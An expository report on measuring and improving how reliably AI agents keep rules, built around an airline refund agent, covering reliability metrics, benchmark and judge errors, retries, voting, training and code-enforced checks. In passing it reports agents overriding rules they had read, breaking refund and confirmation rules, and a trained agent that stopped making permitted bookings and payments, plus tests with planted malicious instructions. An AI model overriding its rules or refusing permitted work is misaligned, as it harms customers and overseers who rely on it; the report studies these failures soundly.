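A rising number of reports is just as ambiguous. If people use agents ten times as much and the breach rate halves, reports will increase fivefold even though the agents have improved. OpenAI's count of 19 cases is ambiguous for the same reason, and also because a company that looks harder for misbehaviour will find more of it.

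The reporting share $r$ probably varies widely between kinds of failure. Lemkin and Yue both noticed the damage quickly and described it in public posts that journalists picked up. When a refund agent pays $420 instead of $240 and all the records agree, nothing prompts anyone to report it. Collections of incidents therefore probably overrepresent sudden, visible failures relative to silent ones.

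Usage data would help, but little of what is public measures how often agents break rules. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites a finding that users approve 93% of the permission requests that coding agents show them. This rate has a proper denominator, but it measures people's decisions rather than agents' breaches, so it misses agents that never ask, as in both of these incidents. It also suggests that a confirmation rule may protect less than intended even when the agent follows it, since people who approve almost everything may approve some mistakes. Voria and colleagues come closest to a rate from real use, with 18,594 opportunities, but only for rules that can be checked in the code.

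Companies that run agents can estimate how often they fail much better than people who rely on public incidents, because the companies also have records of the runs in which nothing went wrong. An airline could take a random sample of its agent's refunds and check in each trajectory whether the customer had said "yes" before the payment. The sample has to be random because looking only at refunds that customers complained about would introduce the same bias that makes public incidents hard to interpret.

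## How instruction-following scores relate to broader measures of reliability

An airline still choosing a model for its refund agent has no runs of its own to sample, so it has to start from published scores. An instruction-following score measures only part of what makes an agent reliable. Rabanser and colleagues, whose severity weights appeared in the first section, have made the most detailed attempt to measure reliability as a whole, and their framework helps show what instruction-following tests leave out.

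### Twelve metrics

The framework takes its four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Dimension | What its metrics cover | Closest instruction-following measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs agree in their result, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | pass^k |
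| Robustness (3) | Accuracy after rewording, tool faults or changes in data format | reliable@k |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | none |
| Safety (2) | How often runs break a constraint, and how badly | all-constraints pass rate |

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed, and there are $T$ tasks, then

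$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$$

(This rearranges the corrected formula in the version at ICML, a machine learning conference. An earlier preprint contained a mistake.) A task that succeeds in five runs out of five scores 1. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. But a task that fails all five times also scores 1, so an agent that refused every refund would get a perfect consistency score. This is the main difference from pass^k, which rewards only repeated success. The score is also slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

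Prompt robustness compares accuracy on reworded tasks with accuracy on the originals:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

Prompt robustness is more lenient than reliable@k because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording. After rewording, it fails ten of those but completes ten others. Its prompt robustness is a perfect 1, although it completed only 70 tasks in both wordings.

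The safety metrics use $v_i$ for the set of constraints broken in run $i$ and $w_i$ for the weight of the most severe breach:

$$S_{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[v_i = \emptyset], \qquad S_{\text{harm}} = 1 - E[w_i \mid v_i \neq \emptyset]$$

Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of the $N$ runs without a breach. It has the same form as an all-constraints pass rate, but covers only the constraints that the tester chose. For τ-bench, these include rules on identity checks, correct amounts and unauthorised changes. The judge model is instructed to flag a cancellation only if the customer neither requested nor confirmed it, so an agent that cancels a requested flight without waiting for an explicit "yes" would probably pass, even though the refund agent's seventh rule forbids this.

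Instruction-following tests do not measure predictability, since they record whether a response met its constraints but not how well the model can judge whether it did. Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. Calibration measures whether confidence matches the success rate, so that tasks rated at 80%, for example, succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier metric combines the two and equals one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result.

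An airline might care more about discrimination than calibration. If the agent gave lower ratings to the refunds it got wrong, a person could check only the low-rated ones.

### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious breaches are rare, and an average would hide them. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have an excellent overall score. They recommend treating safety separately, as a hard limit that allows no decline.

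Their combined safety score has a milder form of the same problem:

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

An agent that commits a low-severity breach (weight 0.25) in 4% of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity breach (weight 1) in 1% of runs. An airline would therefore want the number of severe breaches reported separately.

Because the overall score excludes safety, it also includes little about instruction following. Outcome consistency and prompt robustness each make up one ninth of the score, and compliance is not counted. Overall reliability can therefore improve slowly while agents become much better at keeping rules, as happened in this study.

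### Fifteen models over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and spring 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the most recent. Each model attempted 165 research questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers also gave the agents five casual rewordings of each task, injected tool faults, and changed the format of the data. They turned off random sampling wherever they could, and warn that this may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in use.

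Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

Rule-keeping, the dimension of reliability closest to the refund agent's rules, was the exception to the headline finding of slow progress. On τ-bench, the newest leading models broke constraints markedly less often than older ones, and most of the remaining breaches were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind of breach.

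The severity finding is less secure. The judge model scored errors from 0 to 10, and its instructions defined 6 to 8 as high severity, such as exposing personal data. The harm metric counts those same scores as medium, which may partly explain why it shows few severe breaches.

Outcome consistency stayed low for all models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. The formula suggests another explanation, because weak models that fail the hard tasks every time receive the maximum consistency score on those tasks.

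Models varied widely in their sensitivity to wording. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where a reworded request still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The rewordings weren't always equivalent to the originals. For example, one original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and its rewording asks for the population of Paris, which is easier.

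Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults well but struggle with differences in phrasing. A simple reason is that few faults reach the agent under their published procedure. The software injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, then itself retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail in only $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$ of cases, so the agent sees an error in about 2% of calls. A harsher test might well have produced lower scores.

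Calibration improved in recent models, especially Claude models. On τ-bench, however, every agent was overconfident, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were modestly better than chance at separating successes from failures. The other agents' ratings would not help an airline decide which refunds to double-check.

These results are fairly coarse because each of the 26 airline tasks is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. An agent with no breaches in all 130 ordinary runs could still have a true breach rate as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, or higher if breaches cluster by task. The levels will also have changed since the GPT-6 models came out, although even GPT-6.2 Astra was not fully consistent on easy questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam.

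### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, because one may fail on the same tasks every time and the other unpredictably. Separate measures of consistency and calibration would be unnecessary for a model that always succeeds, because it is automatically consistent and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this but call it "practically vacuous", since current agents are far from perfect and harder benchmarks keep replacing the ones that models master.

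Their formula makes it possible to say how far from perfect an agent must be for this reply to work. If average accuracy is $a$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$C_{\text{out}} \ge 1 - 4a(1-a)$$

At 50% accuracy the lower limit on consistency is 0, so accuracy does not constrain consistency. The limit rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. The reply is therefore convincing for an agent with mid-range accuracy but rather weak for one that completes 99% of its routine work.

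An agent can complete a task correctly while breaking a rule, as even the strongest models sometimes did in ShellBench. Perfect accuracy would not prevent these violations unless accuracy were defined to include following every rule, which would make it the same measure as the all-constraints pass rate.

### How well one score predicts another

There is almost no direct evidence on whether IFEval scores predict how well agents keep rules. If they did, the airline could skip a lot of testing. No study appears to have correlated agents' compliance with scores on IFEval, on IFBench (a later benchmark with a broader range of checkable constraints), or on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, two other instruction-following benchmarks.

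The link is loose even among tests of single responses. Harada and colleagues compared three models with similar IFEval scores:

| Model | IFEval | All ten constraints kept (ManyIFEval) | All six style rules kept (StyleMBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.1 | 19% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.1 | 2% | 11% |

They picked these models because they score similarly on standard benchmarks, so the table can't show how strong the relationship is in general. Their full results for ten models give a rough estimate of the rank correlation between the last two columns, about 0.37 (using o3-mini at its highest effort setting). A value of 1 would mean both tests put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean the orders are unrelated. Ten models are too few to distinguish 0.37 from zero, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's very poor result on one style rule lowers the figure.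 Still, both tests count how often a model follows every instruction in a single response, so a buyer might have expected much closer agreement.

Agents' task success is easier to predict. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used small sets of questions from 19 inexpensive benchmarks to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, including GAIA. Each of 14 models had its scores predicted by a formula fitted to the other 13, and the average error was under four points, with a rank correlation above 0.80. Three of the 19 benchmarks, including IFEval, are devoted to instruction following, but they supply only about 6% of the roughly 59,700 candidate questions, so the result can't be credited to instruction following. The agent benchmarks also measure success rather than compliance.

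Much of this predictability probably comes from general ability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Where models had scores on the same benchmarks, two underlying numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation. Five well-chosen scores predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. That error is tolerable on a benchmark where scores range from 20 to 80, but it is as large as the share of IFEval prompts that the best models still fail.

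When general ability drives everything, a raw correlation between instruction following and agent success means little. If each has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability and there is no other connection between them, they will still have a correlation of $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ with each other. The useful quantity is the partial correlation, which removes the part due to general ability:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

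Here $x$ is the instruction-following score, $y$ is agents' compliance or success, and $z$ is general ability. In the example, the partial correlation between $x$ and $y$, controlling for $z$, is zero. Estimating it well would take many models. With 14 models, even a simple correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.81.

*APTBench* (2025) reports weak and mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks, such as school mathematics and factual knowledge, and agent benchmarks that include the shop and airline tasks of τ²-bench. This is hard to reconcile with two numbers explaining nearly everything. The models compared may have been of similar strength, which can shrink correlations or change their sign. None of the general benchmarks tests instruction following.

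*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that agents usually adhered to their task more than 85% of the time in successful runs, and from about 20% to 100% of the time in failed ones. But it tested only two models, and its definition of adherence includes completing the task, which automatically creates some of the link with success.

By contrast, *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that nearly all the leading models reached the goal of its synthetic tasks, but several scored 20 to 30 points below the strongest on following instructions along the way. Goal completion varied too little among these models to predict the difference in instruction following.

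Two tests of compliance can also disagree. GLM 5.3 had opposite results in Unfinished-Bench and Zhang and colleagues' study. On current evidence, an IFEval score is useful for rejecting weak models, but an airline has little reason to use it to choose between good ones.

### What counts as following an instruction

A high instruction-following score doesn't guarantee useful responses. IFEval's programs check form and ignore content, so a useless response can pass. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a degenerate strategy scored 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, a model from 2019. That result matters little for a model that scores 95, which clearly isn't getting there by accident, but IFEval doesn't check the content of that model's responses either.

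A model may also satisfy an instruction by coincidence. If a coding agent always writes comments, its comments are no evidence that it read the rule requiring them. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore includes a metric that counts only rules opposed to the agent's default behavior. Where possible, it establishes that behavior by running the agent without any rules. Suppose half of a project's rules match an agent's habits, and the agent follows all of those but only 70% of the others. An ordinary per-rule score would be 85%. Coincidental compliance is as good as any other for current users, but the 70% better predicts whether the agent will follow a new rule that doesn't match its habits.

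### When the judge is wrong

Harada and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with checking programs, described in the first section, can be taken a step further. Let $a$ be the true all-constraints pass rate and $f$ the share of failed responses that the judge wrongly passes. If the judge passes every compliant response, the rate it reports is

$$J = a + f(1-a)$$

At five constraints, $J$ was 81.5% and $a$ was 57.4%, which gives $f = 57\%$. At ten, they were 65.7% and 21.3%, which gives $f = 56\%$. So the judge missed about the same share of bad responses at both lengths. The inflation grew because there were more bad responses to miss. (If the judge also rejected some compliant responses, $f$ was higher still.)

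A judge like this compresses the range of scores. Its reported rate could never drop below about 56%, even for a model that broke an instruction every time. If the true rate fell from 50% to 5%, the reported rate would fall only from 78% to 59%, and a tester would greatly underestimate the decline.

The effect on consistency depends on whether the judge repeats its mistakes. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in all five runs of a task. If the judge misses the breach every time, the task looks perfectly reliable. If it instead has an independent 56% chance of missing each breach, the results look random, and outcome consistency averages about 0.21 instead of 1. The airline would then look for randomness in the agent's behavior, even though the agent has a consistent fault that can be fixed.

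Rabanser and colleagues also used GPT-4o as their safety judge. We can't apply the 56% figure here, since spotting a skipped identity check is a different task from counting bullet points, but the absolute violation rates still call for some caution. The downward trend is more reliable. If a judge catches the same fraction of breaches in every model, a fourfold improvement still appears as fourfold. The trend would be misleading only if newer models' breaches were harder to spot, which is possible.

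### When the benchmark is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When the answer key is wrong, an agent can fail a task for obeying the airline's policy, or pass by issuing a refund that the policy forbids.

Wrong answer keys affect the metrics differently. If a wrong key makes a task impossible, every run of it fails, which lowers accuracy and pass^k. If all 24 tasks were like that, no agent could score above 52%. Outcome consistency would rise, because a task that always fails scores 1. Prompt robustness would hardly change, because impossible tasks reduce accuracy on the original and reworded versions by the same proportion. An agent whose confidence was justified would appear overconfident.

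Rabanser and colleagues' comparison of the full and cleaned sets fits this fairly well. Accuracy, predictability and safety improved for almost all agents on the cleaned tasks, while consistency and robustness showed no reliable change. GPT-4o's pass^8 result, reported earlier, comes from the shop tasks, which this error count does not cover.

Even a correct benchmark tests only part of a policy. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, a later version that fixes many errors. They split the airline's policy into separate items and used judge models to find which items each customer's request would violate. They counted an item as covered if at least three tasks challenged it. Coverage was 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 46% with GPT-5.4.

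The figures suggest that many of the policy's prohibitions are rarely or never tested. An agent could have a perfect score and still mishandle a customer who asks for something that none of the 50 tasks includes. Uncovered items may still be tested, though. An item counts as uncovered even if one or two tasks challenge it, and the judges were told to ignore most items about the agent's own conduct, such as checking identity or getting confirmation, even though an agent can break those in almost any task.

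### The evidence that a deployer still needs

Reliability engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition doesn't yet transfer to AI agents in general, because nobody can list every situation a general agent might meet, and people can't agree on what counts as failure. Both problems are much smaller for an agent with a narrow task, such as handling refunds for one airline.

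Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review published in September, argue that a deployer should write a "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. Following roughly their headings, one for the refund agent might look like this:

| Element | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Pay the refunds that the policy allows, and refuse or pass on the rest |
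| Operating conditions | This airline's tickets and customers, with a named version of the model, prompt, tools and harness |
| Definition of failure | A breach of any of the nine necessary rules, graded by severity |
| Exposure | The number of refunds handled, and the number of occasions on which each rule applied |
| Testing before launch | Repeated, reworded and awkward cases, with a check of the whole trajectory |
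| Monitoring | Breaches per thousand refunds in a random sample |
| When the evidence expires | Any change to the model, prompt, tools or policy |

A benchmark score helps only with the pre-launch testing row of this table, and even there, it was measured with someone else's policy and harness. The last row is easy to neglect. If the airline switches to a newer model because it scores higher, its existing monthly compliance record no longer describes the system it runs.

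Raw failure counts, including those from public incident reports, can mislead because they don't account for exposure. Pan and colleagues show this with records of self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019, counting a failure each time a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 failures and Zoox had 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per thousand miles (0.593 compared with 0.083).

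The same records show how clustering can produce a false trend. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. After a correction for this, the decline was no longer distinguishable from zero. An agent's breaches may cluster too, for instance if the harness drops the policy from the context for an afternoon. The airline would then need a longer record to show that its agent was improving than it would if breaches were independent.

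The car records exist because California requires companies to report both events and mileage. Pan and colleagues note that no comparable public collection exists for AI agents. Most of the studies they review use simulated tasks or faults the researchers inserted, so those studies can't show how often agents fail in real use.

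## Experiments on raising compliance

A remedy can make a model more likely to keep each rule, give it more attempts, or catch a breach before it does harm. Suppose an agent keeps each of ten rules independently 95% of the time, so that 59.9% of its responses keep them all. Raising each rate to 98% would increase that to 81.7%. Keeping the original rate but allowing a second attempt could increase it to 83.9%. This requires a way to identify which response keeps all the rules, and the two attempts must fail independently, but in practice each condition often fails.

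### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva tested each of three remedies on three models, using prompts from her constraint-counting experiment. Her main measure was the threshold at which fewer than half of the responses satisfied every constraint.

The first remedy, an instruction to plan before writing, did not raise compliance. The control prompts had the same output limit but no planning instruction. At eight constraints, her fitted curves give a per-constraint pass rate of 64% with or without the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always wrote the plan, but they may already do whatever planning helps as part of their ordinary reasoning.

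Vasileva tested self-correction by asking each model to check and revise its own response. This moved the threshold by about one constraint. The all-constraints pass rate rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek, the weakest of the three models, gained the most, probably because it had left more errors that were easy to find.

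The last remedy, best-of-5, adds attempts. The model answers five times, and the prompt counts as a success if any answer satisfies every constraint. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

At $p = 33\%$, five attempts would succeed 86.5% of the time, a gain of 53.5 points, which is about the largest gain five attempts would give at any $p$. For GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, the formula predicted gains of 51 to 54 points, but the largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points.

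The five answers almost always differed in wording, but the models kept failing on the same prompts. If a model can never satisfy 44% of the prompts and satisfies each of the others on 60% of attempts, one attempt succeeds on 33.6% of prompts and five attempts on 55.4%. The second attempt contributes 13 points of that 22-point gain, and the fifth contributes less than one. A developer whose model keeps failing on the same prompts should probably retry once or twice and then send the case elsewhere.

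Dong and colleagues also had their best results with extra attempts, in this case rejection sampling, which generates several responses and discards those that fail a check. It made models more reliable across reworded requests than prediction-based methods or further training did, and it lifted the small Qwen3-4B above Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest open model in their ordinary test.

### What a retry needs

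Best-of-5 works only if something can pick out the good answer. Vasileva used checking programs for this, but many real rules have no such program. A judge model can be used instead, but the GPT-4o judge discussed earlier passed about 56% of bad responses. If a model complies a third of the time and the harness accepts the first answer this kind of judge passes, only 47% of accepted answers will comply. Allowing more attempts doesn't raise that share, because the judge keeps accepting bad answers.

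A retry also can't undo an action such as sending money, so the refund agent should retry while the refund is still a draft.

### Reminders, notes and shorter contexts

Repeating instructions can raise the per-constraint rate. Kutomanov reports that in MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark in which requirements accumulate over a conversation, repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 points on average. The models could evidently meet many requirements that they missed when the instructions were scattered over earlier turns.

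*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Avni Mittal, 2026) reports a similar recovery, but the cause is less clear. Three models completed an IFEval writing task under a formatting constraint, along with extra work such as arithmetic problems. They followed the constraint in 67% to 88% of responses. With a different prompt format, they followed it in 90% to 100%. The new format put the constraint under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow it, but it also dropped the original writing task, so the models had less to do. Compliance with the new format was mostly higher than when the models did the writing task with no extra work, which suggests that the easier prompts explain part of the gain.

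Notes are another way to keep information in view, but they didn't help in the long tasks that Khanal and colleagues tested. Their agents could save observations to a scratchpad, which the harness then added to the system prompt at every turn. On tasks that take a human more than half an hour, none of the ten models got a higher partial-credit score with the scratchpad. They count six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but two of the six lost only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of the "unaffected" models lost at least as much. The clearest losses were 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral Small. The repeated notes used up some of each run's limited input, which may explain part of the loss. The scores measure task completion rather than compliance, so a scratchpad that holds only the rules might still improve compliance.

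In the artificial tasks of Shubhra Mittal (a different author), shortening the context made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. With the full history, each doubling of the steps cut the odds of success by about 36%. When the harness kept only the most recent turns and a summary of the current state, each doubling cut the odds by half. Developers often shorten contexts to save money, and the OpenClaw incident suggests that this can go wrong when the summary leaves out a rule.

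### Training

Training can raise the per-constraint rate without extra attempts at run time. Kutomanov describes one such result from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of 1,645 expert-written dialogues with up to 20 criteria each. A judge model checks each response, which passes only if it meets every criterion. Reinforcement learning that rewarded Llama 4 Maverick for meeting all the criteria raised its score by 6.7 points.

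A gain of that size may need only a small improvement on each criterion. With ten independent criteria, raising the share of responses that meet all of them from 50% to 56.7% requires raising the pass rate on each from 93.3% to 94.5%.

Yu trained agents on rules about actions, using the policy-checking program described earlier. The agents learned to prefer successful runs without a violation over runs with one, which were cut off just after the forbidden call. The training needed only 113 pairs of examples.

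The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3% on AgentDojo tasks held out from training. When the bad examples were failed runs without violations, the share fell only to 31.9%, so the policy verdicts account for most of the improvement. The test tasks include planted malicious instructions, so the gain may differ in ordinary use.

Part of the gain came from the agent avoiding useful actions. One banking rule forbade payments to recipients that the user hadn't named and that didn't appear in the account's history. The rule wrongly rejected the only successful payments in the training runs, so the agent had no good example of a payment to learn from. After training, the agent made 2.2 permitted payments per 100 runs, down from 24.4.

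The same kind of training had a worse result on τ²-bench's airline tasks, which are closer to ordinary use. The agent stopped changing bookings, making no changes in 60 runs and therefore no forbidden ones. Its success rate fell from 40.0% before this stage of training to 31.7%. It could still succeed in some runs because some customers should get no change.

### Small steps and voting

Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each piece. They calculate that this could raise Qwen3 30B's success rate on their longest tasks from 34.3% to 75.8%, the model's rate on short tasks. But they didn't test this, and the calculation assumes that a whole job succeeds as often as one of its pieces. If each of four pieces independently succeeded 75.8% of the time, all four would succeed only 33.0% of the time. Splitting a task helps only if it makes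 the pieces easier or lets the system catch errors between them.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did both. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves one disk at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. They wanted to test whether a language model could carry out a very long procedure without a mistake, even though a short program can solve the puzzle.

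Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, covered one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned its next move and the new positions. The system repeated each call until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ above one half and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

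$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error:

| Lead required ($k$) | One error per 1,000 calls | One error per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 35% | 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

The system completed the puzzle without an error using a lead of three. That took at least three million calls, but the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Giving each call more steps would have cost far more, because two long answers rarely agree exactly. At one error per 100 steps, the cost formula implies that 500 steps per call would cost about 150 times as much as one step per call.

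Voting uses extra attempts and chooses among the answers by agreement, so it needs no verifier. It works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. A few steps were harder in the full run, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded badly formatted and overlong answers instead of repairing them, which reduced repeated errors.

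Vasileva's prompts, by contrast, produced the same failures on every attempt, and voting can make such failures more likely. If each call has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three lowers the chance of a right decision to 23%.

The method also requires someone to know the steps in advance and describe the complete situation in a short prompt. This is why a very short context worked here but not in Shubhra Mittal's experiment. Some steps in a refund meet these requirements, such as working out the refundable part of a fare from a table. The conversation with the customer is harder to divide up because it depends on what the customer says.

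### Rules enforced in code

The remedies so far rely on a model to apply the rule. The alternative is to put a check between the agent and its tools that blocks forbidden calls before they run, including calls made by mistake. Many agents in Unfinished-Bench read a rule and decided to override it. The check can stop this too, but only if it covers every route to the action, including emergency options.

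Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, compared a policy in the prompt with a separate guard that judges each proposed tool call. They trained the guard, a small language model called Qwen3-14B, on examples of permitted and forbidden calls. The requests came from a model used to provoke violations, so the violation rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| | Violation went through | Permitted request refused or blocked |
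|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Trained guard checking the calls of an agent without the policy | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The guard outperformed the prompt on both measures but was far from perfect. Shang and colleagues designed it for policies that nobody has turned into code, and note that developers can use exact checks directly where they exist.

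Yu's program is a check of that kind. Qwen3-8B attempted 20 airline tasks three times each. With no check in place, 88.5% of its booking changes broke a rule. When the program blocked forbidden calls, that share fell to 18.6%, and the number of successful runs rose from 13 to 18 out of 60. Most of the remaining violations probably broke rules the program didn't enforce, because it covered ten rules while Yu measured violations against a more complete set of 16.

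Checks in code can also block legitimate actions. On AgentDojo, turning on the program lowered the share of tasks completed from 35.5% to 32.2%, and on the travel tasks from 33.3% to 19.0%.

Wrong blocks accumulate over a run, as errors do. If a check wrongly blocks a share $\alpha$ of permitted calls and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in a run with $n$ permitted calls is $1-(1-\alpha)^n$. Shang and colleagues tested their guard on a separate set of recorded runs with about 15 calls each, and it blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 harmless runs. A false alarm rate of 7% per call would be enough to produce that result.

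Yu recommends replaying successful past runs through the rules before switching them on, to find legitimate actions that the rules would block. This check takes little effort, and it found mistakes in all three AgentDojo rule sets.

A rule belongs in code if a program can check it before the agent acts, using records that the agent can't alter. A refund limit qualifies because the program only has to compare two numbers. A rule that the customer must agree to the refund doesn't qualify, because the program would have to interpret replies such as "go on then".

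### Rebuilding the refund agent

By that test, seven of the refund agent's ten rules belong in code:

| | Rule | Applied by | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify identity | code | The booking tools work only after a successful identity check |
| 2 | Only this customer's bookings | code | The tools return no other bookings |
| 3 | Ticket qualifies | model | The model weighs the fare conditions against the customer's circumstances |
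| 4 | Partly flown trips to a human | code | The payment tool checks the flight records |
| 5 | Refund limit | code | The payment tool compares the amount with the price paid |
| 6 | Original payment method | code | The payment program looks up the account itself |
| 7 | Explicit "yes" | model | The model interprets the customer's reply |
| 8 | Refund once | code | The database accepts one refund per booking |
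| 9 | Valid JSON | code | A program builds the JSON from separate fields |
| 10 | Under 80 words | model | A program counts the words and asks for a rewrite if necessary |

Part of Rule 3 could move into code, since many tickets have simple conditions. Rule 7 could move too if the airline replaced the typed "yes" with a button below the refund details. Rule 10 is optional, so the calculation below leaves it out.

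The effect on 1,000 refund requests depends on four assumptions, which are illustrative rather than measured:

- The agent keeps each of the nine necessary rules in 99% of runs, independently.
- The code and the records it uses are correct, so no breach of a rule in code takes effect.
- When the code blocks a real breach, the agent corrects it half the time and otherwise passes the case to staff.
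- The code also wrongly blocks 2% of the remaining requests, and these go to staff.

| | Handled correctly by the agent | A necessary rule broken | Sent to staff after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine rules in the prompt | 914 | 86 | 0 |
| Seven rules in code | 928 | 19 | 53 |
| Eight in code, with a confirmation button | 933 | 9 | 58 |

Moving seven rules into code reduces breaches by more than three quarters, even though the model follows rules no better than before. This reduction doesn't depend much on whether failures are independent. Only rules 3 and 7 can still be broken, each at a rate of 1%. If those rates hold among the requests that go through, at most 2% of those requests can involve a breach, however the failures cluster.

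The number of refunds the agent handles correctly is much more sensitive to wrong blocks. With seven rules in code, that number drops below the original 914 once the code wrongly blocks more than about 3.5% of requests. At 10%, the agent would handle 852 correctly and send 131 to staff. The airline might still prefer that to 86 breaches, since an employee can complete a refund that the code wrongly blocked. But it would need enough staff to handle the extra requests.
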